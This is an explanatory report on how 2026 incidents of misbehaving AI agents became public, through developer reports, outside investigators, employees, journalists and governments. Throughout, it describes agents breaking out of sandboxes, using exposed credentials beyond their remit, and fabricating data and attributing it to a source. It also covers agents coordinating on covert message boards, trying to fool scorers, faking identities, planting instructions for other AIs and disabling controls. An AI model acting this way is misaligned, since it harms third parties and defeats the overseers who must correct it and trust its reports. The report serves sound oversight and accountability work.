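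OpenAI published its reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), the scope includes cases where models acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight. Any employee can request an investigation and public disclosure, and according to ITPro, technical staff decide. An analyst quoted by ABC News called the process a step in the right direction but said it "remains internal and voluntary".

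The six cases were quite different from one another:

- An unreleased research model put instructions to ignore its normal constraints into the summaries it wrote for itself to continue long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes from the user and to invent missing data.
- A model answering a question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key for an online service and used it without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had requested.
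- A model that had correctly worked out which lakes exceeded a certain size uploaded a file to the public internet so that it could cite the file as a source. It did not tell the user.
- Agents used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents that had to work with local files only shared files through a public hosting site.

In the cases involving the uploaded file, the access key and the public file sharing, agents went beyond their tasks and into outside services. The reports describe no effect on anyone else's systems from the edited summaries, but these matter because a model that edits its own notes can mislead its user and, later, itself. OpenAI chose these cases for what they reveal about misalignment, which is not always what makes something an incident. A developer that blames a badly configured test might conclude that it has no misalignment to report. Anthropic largely blamed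 this kind of error in July, but published its cases anyway.

The new rules were also meant to speed up publication. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI will now publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour, and gives discovery dates that show how slow the old practice was. OpenAI discovered the access-key and lake cases on May 25, almost four months before it published them. It discovered the Sol case on July 9 and the most recent case, the 27 altered summaries, on August 9, more than five weeks before publication.

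OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six reports as a measure of how often misalignment occurs. The warning is fair, because 27 altered summaries would be alarming among a thousand but negligible among a hundred million. Anthropic's July figure of six runs out of 141,006 can be read as a rate for the runs it searched. Reports of single cases, however many there are, do not give a rate unless the developer also publishes the number of runs behind them.

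On September 25, nine days after the framework appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The disclosure was more important than a list of odd behaviours would have been because the affected organisations were public bodies this time.

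OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is closer to an account of safeguards than to an incident report. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now monitors most internal and external use of its models, including all internal use with tools. It concluded from what happened in July that isolated computing environments cannot contain highly capable models by themselves. Readers also need to know about the incidents to judge whether OpenAI's changes work. California's attorney general sued the company on November 16, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his untested claim that OpenAI had published 27 of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents.

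### OpenAI's successive accounts of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident in stages over five weeks. Each stage added a good deal:

| Date | Form | What OpenAI disclosed for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Blog post | Its models had carried out the attack during a test. They had got out through an unknown flaw in a package service and were looking for solutions to the test. |
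| July 28 and 29 | Updates to the post | The package service was Artifactory. Agents had also used accounts on four other services. METR and Redwood Research would examine the models' behaviour. |
| August 5 | Conference talk | The events went back to May. Agents had shared a message board, caused an outage and broken into OpenAI's own cloud systems. |
| August 26 | Blog post and technical report | An internal team had seen warning signs in May. Training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. |

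OpenAI published the first account a day after linking the attack to its own agents, and called the findings preliminary. Publishing quickly was useful to other companies that might have been attacked through the same flaws. But the post left out the models' reasoning and when OpenAI had found out. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more detail, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident.

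OpenAI's updates came out at the same time as Hugging Face's report but were much shorter, with seven bullet points compared to Hugging Face's 23 pages. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had contributed to the Hugging Face report and planned to give more of its own account in the following weeks.

The August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference was the first account of how the incident had developed inside OpenAI. It existed only as a short, dense video, so Willison (2026) turned it into a written chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. He wondered whether the run that began in May was really a test, but concluded that it was training because the speakers called it that and mentioned a reward signal. OpenAI's written account three weeks later confirmed that the message board had first appeared in training.

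Several statements from July looked different by the end of August, including OpenAI's account of who noticed the attack. After describing how the models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". Its staff had noticed agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI's sentence was literally defensible, but it gave the false impression that the company had caught the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported as a main finding that OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened.

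OpenAI also wrote in July that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models had used a great deal of computing power to escape. By August it was clear that agents had been escaping through the same package service since late May. The July account made the latest in a series of escapes look like an exceptional feat during one test.

The description of the models changed too. OpenAI at first called the more capable one a "pre-release model", which suggested that it would soon be released. A week later, it said the model was a research prototype that it had never planned to release and had since locked away. It added: "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." This statement covered only the Hugging Face incident, and few readers in July would have thought to ask what related models had done inside OpenAI's own network. Axios found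 in the August report that another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had used a signing key left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access to an OpenAI system. That happened in a separate test, so it did not contradict the July statement.

In July, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model. In August, it said that the research model had driven the main break-in, while Sol agents had reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset there.

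OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive changed most. On July 21, it wrote that all the evidence showed the models were intent on finding a solution to ExploitGym. In August, it reported that most of the agents already had the correct answers, which they had worked out from the test's public code. They had read that the scorer also checked whether an agent had found its answer by the intended method, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the agents gained nothing. OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a main cause, but its August account is much closer to the outside investigators' conclusion that the agents were trying to fool the scorer.

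A smaller difference between the accounts affects whether OpenAI seems to have known about the agents' messages when it deleted them. In Willison's chronology, the deletion was one of OpenAI's responses to the July 4 outage, which would suggest that the people responding knew about the messages. In the August post, OpenAI describes the deletion as a side effect of rebuilding the service and writes that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. Willison was summarising a video and may have compressed this point, which is a risk when a company gives its fullest account so far in a talk.

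OpenAI's final account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also had gaps. About seven of its 37 pages cover planned improvements. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's shorter report, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. The accompanying blog post did quote several messages and pieces of reasoning, but readers had to put the two documents together.

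Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a developer can use unchanged or adapt, and OpenAI did not answer her question about this. Instructions can make a large difference, as Anthropic showed when it replayed the Opus 4.7 attack with an explicit prohibition. Without OpenAI's prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether its agents ignored a clear limit or never received one.

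## What outside evaluators and investigators report

Wijk and two colleagues, outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident, report that OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to one software flaw and warned that it would fail if it got in any other way. The agents were therefore working around at least one clear limit, though it remains unclear whether the prompt also put other companies' systems off limits.

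Outside evaluators learn about incidents in three ways. Something goes wrong in a test they are running, they collect cases from several developers and publish them together, or a developer gives them access after an incident. The most important factor is who holds the transcripts. Evaluators have the records of their own tests, but they need a developer's cooperation for nearly everything else.

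### Incidents in evaluators' own tests

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Incident Report* (2026), about an incident in its own tests on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs.

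AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents caused trouble by using access they already had, and did not have to break out of anything.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had been going on since July 25. AISI concedes that its general security monitoring caught this after the fact and that nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. AISI might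 have noticed much later if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

AISI went back through all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Most were part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent researched the people who maintained the open-source project, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages directly to people, some containing harmful code, and planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might pick them up. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm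 was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

AISI reports the number of runs as well as the incidents, so the models' rates can be compared. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had none in their combined 44 runs. A developer that tests only its own models cannot make this kind of comparison. Anthropic's July search found incidents in a far smaller share of runs, but the two figures are not comparable, because AISI's agents had open internet access and a hard task. AISI's runs were also not independent of each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. That agent's behaviour may have raised the count for the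 others.

The causes are less clear. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. But in some runs the agent went beyond the scope even though it had everything it needed. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had seen no need to. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes AISI's longer technical report as saying that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet. Oddly, OpenAI's account is harsher on its own model. OpenAI said that its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways that the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Perhaps the prompt prohibited some uses of the internet but not others, or perhaps different runs had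 different prompts.

AISI also says its evidence is mixed on whether the agent thought it was inside a fictional exercise. This caution looks wise, because Anthropic made stronger claims about its own models' beliefs in July and had to withdraw them in September.

Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached, and contacted other affected parties. It is searching its past tests for similar behaviour. Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That suspicion is weaker for AISI's report than for a developer's, because AISI has no model to sell. AISI also disclosed that its own choices had made the incident possible, although this was embarrassing.

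#### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026 a test by Trajectory Labs, a private AI safety company, went wrong in a similar way. The company wanted to see what agents do when a task has no solution. It asked them to get the official answers to nonexistent problems supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that belongs to the research organisation Epoch AI. The prompts repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. AndreyEx (2026), a Russian-language site that relays a BleepingComputer report on both organisations' published accounts, gives the fullest chronology.

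On October 20, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator credentials and for the logs of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch AI noticed, and set up a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some of them posing as Epoch AI employees or as auditors who needed the data. They also sent 36,411 requests to a decoy interface. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* speaks of 80 agents, which may be the number in the whole experiment.)

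Trajectory Labs learned of the problem separately, by rereading its agents' transcripts, and warned Epoch AI the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On October 23 some agents worked out that they were looking at a copy, found the real site's network address and connected to it directly. Trajectory Labs blocked the site's addresses, but an agent found another one. Trajectory Labs then blocked all direct connections, and an agent fetched the site's public pages through an outside web-reading service. Agents also used a shared package cache as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done, and one used a technique posted there to get credentials from a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site.

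From October 26 Epoch AI took part knowingly, and the agents sent its decoy more than 65,000 further requests. Trajectory Labs finally moved to environments with no internet connection. There the agents tried to switch off a dummy control that was supposedly blocking the network, and they succeeded in all three completed runs. The control did not provide the actual isolation, so disabling it does not mean that the agents got out. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on November 2.

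Press coverage followed on November 16, less than four weeks after the first probe, which is quick compared with the developers' disclosures. It probably helped that both sides had noticed the activity and had records of it, so neither could have kept the matter quiet alone. According to Tom’s Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs admitted that it had not asked Epoch AI's permission and had used too few safeguards, and it is now preparing recommendations for experiments of this kind.

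The episode is weak evidence of how often agents attack websites in ordinary tests, because few operators give an agent an impossible task and forbid it to quit. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this. An affected organisation can count the requests that reach it, but it usually has to rely on others to identify what sent them. If GeekWeek is right that Google launched the model on October 13, the model was already on the market when it was tested. The case still helps explain how incidents become public, because Google, the developer, was neither the operator nor the target and learned of the incident from others. Punto Informatico could not establish whether Google had changed anything in response.

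#### Evaluators that have less to report, or report elsewhere

METR, the nonprofit that took part in the investigation at OpenAI, also runs agents in its own tests. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan, and promised a more detailed update. An initial scan is weak reassurance, because Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts.

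An evaluator working under contract may inform its clients but not the public. Irregular, whose tests also led to incidents at Google and Meta, notified the developers in late July, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. The public accounts came later from the developers and the press.

### METR's collection of 44 incidents

Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published evidence that agents at several companies were breaking out of sandboxes. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. The report includes 44 incidents, and the terms under which METR worked affect how to interpret that number.

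METR (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, with access to the models' chains of thought, and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

According to The Decoder, agents in these incidents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from sandboxes or gave themselves unauthorized access rights. Others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. METR rated each incident on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits the user intended, for example by getting around a safeguard or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness covers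 what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user, erasing evidence or choosing the approach least likely to get it caught.

The word "knowingly" makes this collection different from one based on outside effects. An agent that breaks into a real company because it sincerely thinks the company is part of an exercise scores low for overreach, even though the company has suffered an intrusion. An agent that invents a test result and hides the fact may score high for deceptiveness without affecting anyone else's systems. METR's choice makes sense for studying whether agents would attempt harmful actions, but finding out how many organisations had been affected would require a different way of counting.

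The approval rule matters more, because a company could keep an incident out of the public report without editing METR's text, by withholding permission to disclose the evidence. METR presumably saw more than it published, since it needed separate private reports to discuss the rest. The 44 cases are therefore best read as examples of what agents at the leading companies do, not as a count of what happened there. They also cannot be used to rank the companies, because a company that searched hard and shared freely would look worse than one that did neither.

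The arrangement still got four competitors to show internal evidence to the same outsider, which no public process had done. It probably helped that none of them had to disclose alone. An evaluator who has seen cases from several companies can also recognise a pattern in what looks to each company like an isolated oddity.

### What the investigators at OpenAI found

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt visited its offices from July 29 to July 31. That was supposed to be the whole visit, but OpenAI invited them back for two days on August 5 and again on August 15.

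At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had touched the main message board. This gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts after duplicates were removed, all including the models' raw reasoning. They also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. If the work had ended after two days, as planned, its conclusions would have rested on OpenAI's selection of the relevant runs.

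Wijk and colleagues used this material to reconstruct how the attack came about. The tasks came from ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators meant every target to be exploitable through the specified flaw, but they estimate that 30 to 40% are not. Agents given one of these targets started looking for ways to cheat, and many tried the package store, where they noticed traces of other agents at work.

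On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task asked for help by creating a folder in the store's cache. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours, and about 1,200 had by July 13. They soon worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the correct answer to every task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned".

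Much of what the agents did next was meant to get around this imagined check. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Its share of assignments on the board fell from about a fifth on July 9 to about a twentieth by July 11, and other agents delegated its tasks further. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received tasks that originated with the coordinator. Some agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version. Others tried to alter transcripts or interfere with the scoring.

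Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator assigned "recruiters" to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. Several did, and some crashed their own runs. This let the group learn things that no single agent could have found out, such as what happened after an agent submitted its answer and stopped running.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join, and by the afternoon about 700 were taking part. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90%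 took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They went along with it because they thought the research would be useful and they tended to help their "peers". At least one declined, reasoning that another agent was probably behind the malicious datasets and that it should stay away.

The investigators' numbers are fairly reliable. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many transcripts had gaps and some contained false entries that agents had planted. The account of what agents intended is less reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which three people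 could only spot-check.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI model that summarised the transcript failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent reviewed the case for the investigators and suggested that the summarising model might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the plan. The investigators found no sign that the summarising model or the reviewer was lying. They worry that the model tends to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it is reading about, so their report may make the agents look better intentioned than they were.

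### The terms, compared with what METR had asked for

METR followed its usual policy and took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by the investigators' estimate. The investigators were always free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report had used more than 100, so the published version paraphrases some of them. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

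OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. The two documents came out on the same day, so readers could easily assume that one confirmed the other.

The investigation was to cover June 26 to July 13 and answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test itself. OpenAI asked for the question about the test's influence. That question suited the company, since a badly designed test shifts some of the blame elsewhere, but the answer was informative. An agent with an impossible task has good reason to look for a way around it, and there were thousands of chances for that to happen in ExploitGym.

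On July 28, the day before it agreed to this scope, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder summarises what it asked for, and Wijk and colleagues list several topics from it that their own work left out. Side by side, they look like this:

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved | Covered: about 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
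| The conditions of the incident | Covered as regards the agents' instructions and the design of the test |
| Which safeguards were active | Touched on: the cyber classifiers were off, but how well safeguards worked was out of scope |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Covered |
| Whether agents tried to deceive or conceal | Covered |
| Whether copies of a model colluded | Covered |
| Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern | Left out |
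| Whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Left out |
| How training gave rise to the behaviour | Left out |
| Whether the planned fixes would address the causes | Left out |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None reported, and training was out of scope |
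| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site, spread over two and a half weeks |

METR had accepted in its proposal that a narrower first investigation could get basic facts to the public sooner, and this one did. But OpenAI and the investigators left out the topics that bear on whether something similar will happen again. OpenAI has since written that training reinforced some of the behaviour and that its new monitors would have caught the attack. No outsider checked either statement as part of this investigation.

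The investigation's dates also limited it less than its questions did. OpenAI chose June 26 as the start because agents first gained administrator control of the package store then, and July 13 as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Critics have concentrated on what this period excludes, such as the messages in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems that continued until July 19. But all seven questions concern the agents, their instructions or the test, and none covers what people at OpenAI knew and did. The investigators therefore could not properly examine the decision on June 27 to let the test continue after staff had discovered the agents' messages, although it falls within the period. A faster response by OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but the public depends on the company's own timeline to learn how its staff responded.

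### Was it independent?

When Wijk and colleagues posted their report on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, several readers objected to calling it independent. OpenAI had fixed the period, restricted the questions, supplied the computing for the analysis and kept the right to remove non-public material. Everyone involved also knew that OpenAI could decline to invite the same people next time. One reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US transport accidents, required by law if companies would not agree to it.

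Others objected that the investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the incident. One reader said this approach would fail badly if models really were working together against the people studying them. Some asked why the investigators had not used another company's model, or whether OpenAI had forbidden it. The report does not explain the choice of model.

The harshest critic thought that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised that the agents' coordination had begun before the period they were given. The critic was only partly right. The board that the agents used for the attack dates from July 8, and the investigators had the transcripts of the agents that built it up. But agents at OpenAI had been making such boards since May, some of them in training, and the investigators could not explain how the agents picked up the habit from a period that started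 in late June. A reply in the discussion correctly said that root causes had been out of scope, but the critic was objecting to that limit.

The investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They say OpenAI gave them access during its own inquiry, answered their questions openly and provided more data when they asked. Some readers agreed that even a limited report was much better than only the company's version.

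The investigators also acknowledge in a footnote that they knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims but do not identify the affected passages in the footnote.

That admission is better evidence for the critics' main point than anything they had. Investigators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be gentle, even if they mean well. This probably does the most damage to tone and emphasis, where nobody can point to a false statement. "Excellent precedent" is a judgement of that kind, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

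The findings about the agents deserve more confidence because they were unflattering to OpenAI and contradicted its July explanation of the agents' motive. If the investigators had withdrawn, as their harshest critic wanted, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to correct itself.

The investigators weighed the evidence independently, but the selection of the evidence and the questions was not very independent. The report is a good source on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but it can't be used to judge whether OpenAI handled the incident well.

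### Embedded evaluators and the reviews to come

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. An evaluator who is already inside during an incident has advantages over one who arrives two weeks later. In July, an embedded evaluator outside the chain of command might have heard about the agents' messages while there was still time to stop the test, and would have known which logs existed before anyone had to choose what to hand over.

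The investigators at OpenAI in the summer were in the building and on good terms with the staff, but they still could not run the main model, look into training or publish without the company's review. Embedded evaluators will face the same limits unless their agreements give them the right to choose which runs to examine and to report incidents the developer would prefer to keep private. They may also find it harder to be blunt about colleagues they see every day. As long as the arrangements are voluntary, a developer can narrow or end them.

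METR has also agreed to examine Anthropic's first three incidents, and preparations for that review led to the discovery of the fourth. AISI intends to have METR review its incident too, but was still working out the scope when it published.

Much therefore depends on one nonprofit. METR collects incidents from four competing developers, has investigated one of them, has agreed to investigate another, and takes part in OpenAI's pilot. It says its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". If a blunt report damaged its relationship with one developer, METR could lose access to that company's incidents, models and unpublished evidence.

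## What comes out through staff, journalists, governments and courts

METR can get access to a developer's internal information only if the developer agrees. Employees already have access, journalists can publish without the developer's consent, and a state can subpoena documents. These routes have exposed incidents that developers had kept private, though usually in less technical detail than a developer's own report.

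### Researchers' anecdotes

People who train and test models often mention odd behaviour in posts, interviews and talks. Readers can check some of these stories against a document.

On May 22, 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at the company, described one such behaviour on X. He wrote that if the model thought a user was doing something seriously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators or try to lock the user out of systems. The post was misleading because it left out the test conditions, and many readers thought it described the product. Bowman deleted it and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. Anthropic's system card for the model confirmed both the behaviour and the conditions.

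Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that Claude had cheated in training after being told not to, then decided it must be a "bad person" and become destructive in other ways. Anthropic's researchers had published the underlying experiment two months earlier. They had taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where they knew those methods would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage research code and fake good behaviour.

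The paper confirms the behaviour but also shows that the researchers had set out to produce it, which a reader of the anecdote could easily miss. The claim that the model judged its own character is an interpretation, though it has some support because much of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting.

People affected by an incident also speak about it publicly. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on television on August 2, 2026 that he thought the July attack on his company was the first time "something quite autonomous" had done anything like it. Delangue was well placed to describe that attack, but he had no way of knowing what had happened elsewhere. Anthropic's earliest known case, for example, dates from January. The attack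 on Hugging Face may still have been the first on that scale.

OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference held up better, since the company's written report confirmed its main points three weeks later.

An anecdote from someone in a position to know is decent evidence that something happened at least once. It doesn't show how often it happens, because nobody posts about the thousands of runs in which nothing odd occurred. It also tends to leave out the details that determine whether the event was an incident at all: what the instructions were, whether the target was real, and whether the researchers were trying to provoke the behaviour. Anecdotes are most useful as leads, because if a researcher mentions a model and a rough date, an investigator knows which transcripts to ask for.

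### What employees may disclose

Confidentiality agreements are one reason the stories stay vague. They usually cover anything non-public that an employee learns at work, including transcripts, unreleased models and security failures. A non-disparagement clause also forbids criticism, even when it is based on public facts. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to accept such a clause for life or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then removed the clause from its departure papers and told former employees it would not enforce it.

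A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them enough. Those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

California addressed part of this problem in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to report certain incidents. It also forbids them to punish employees for disclosing certain dangers, or to use contracts or policies to prevent such disclosures. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation, and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

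The protection has four limits that matter for incidents before release:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who comes across a strange transcript while training a model may not qualify.
- It covers disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues inside the company. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to the organisation whose systems an agent entered.
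- The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's own rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".
- The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event.

The OpenAI team that noticed agents leaving each other messages in May 2026 would have struggled to meet that last test. The messages were a clear sign that the sandbox had failed, but they were hardly evidence of an approaching disaster. An employee would do better to argue that the company had violated SB 53, for example by making a misleading public statement about its safeguards against catastrophic risk.

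California also has an older and broader whistleblower law, which protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of a statute. An agent's break-in looks like a computer crime, but such crimes usually require intent. It is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a developer that did not know what its agents were doing, so few employees would want to rely on this law.

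OpenAI's own reporting rules allow more people to raise concerns, since any employee can request an investigation, but the company can change those rules. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim.

### Google, Meta and the press

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, the firm that also supplied Anthropic's test environments. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

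Irregular had notified the developers in late July, so Google had known for at least a month. Other developers with incidents in Irregular's tests went public sooner. Anthropic published its account on July 30, and Meta made a statement about its case on August 5. Late detection therefore does not explain why Google's case became public in September rather than August. Google may have had reasons to wait, such as warning the three companies first, but Anthropic also had companies to warn and still published within a week of finding its first cases.

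Three developers had incidents in tests from the same supplier, which suggests a problem in how the tests were built as well as in the models. Nobody could have seen this from one developer's disclosure. If the Journal had not reported on Google's incident, outsiders would have known of only two.

A developer's confirmation makes a press report far more reliable because it establishes that the event happened, but it may not establish much else. Reporters can rarely get a count of runs or the model's reasoning from a source, and a company answering a newspaper's question has little reason to volunteer them. The press is also less reliable on numbers. Axios's report of tens of thousands of cases, for example, is hard to weigh without knowing what the companies counted as a case.

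Competitors sometimes report incidents. In October, the developer Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). A competitor can test a model without its maker's permission and publish the result, but it gains when customers lose trust in that model, so readers need the transcript to judge its claim.

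### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its agents' earlier activity. It notified the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the event, and the case came up at a parliamentary hearing on October 6.

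OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion for most of the twelve weeks. The rest of the delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI waited at least ten days, and possibly more than five weeks, to tell a government about an intrusion into a government system, depending on when in August it made the discovery. Anthropic notified the organisations in its July cases within four days of starting to look. A company reasonably needs some time to work out what its agent touched, but it can send a short first notice before it finishes that work.

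Events moved faster after the notice, and the hearing took place less than four weeks later. A government that learns of an intrusion can publicly question its own officials and the company, which a small business in the same position cannot do.

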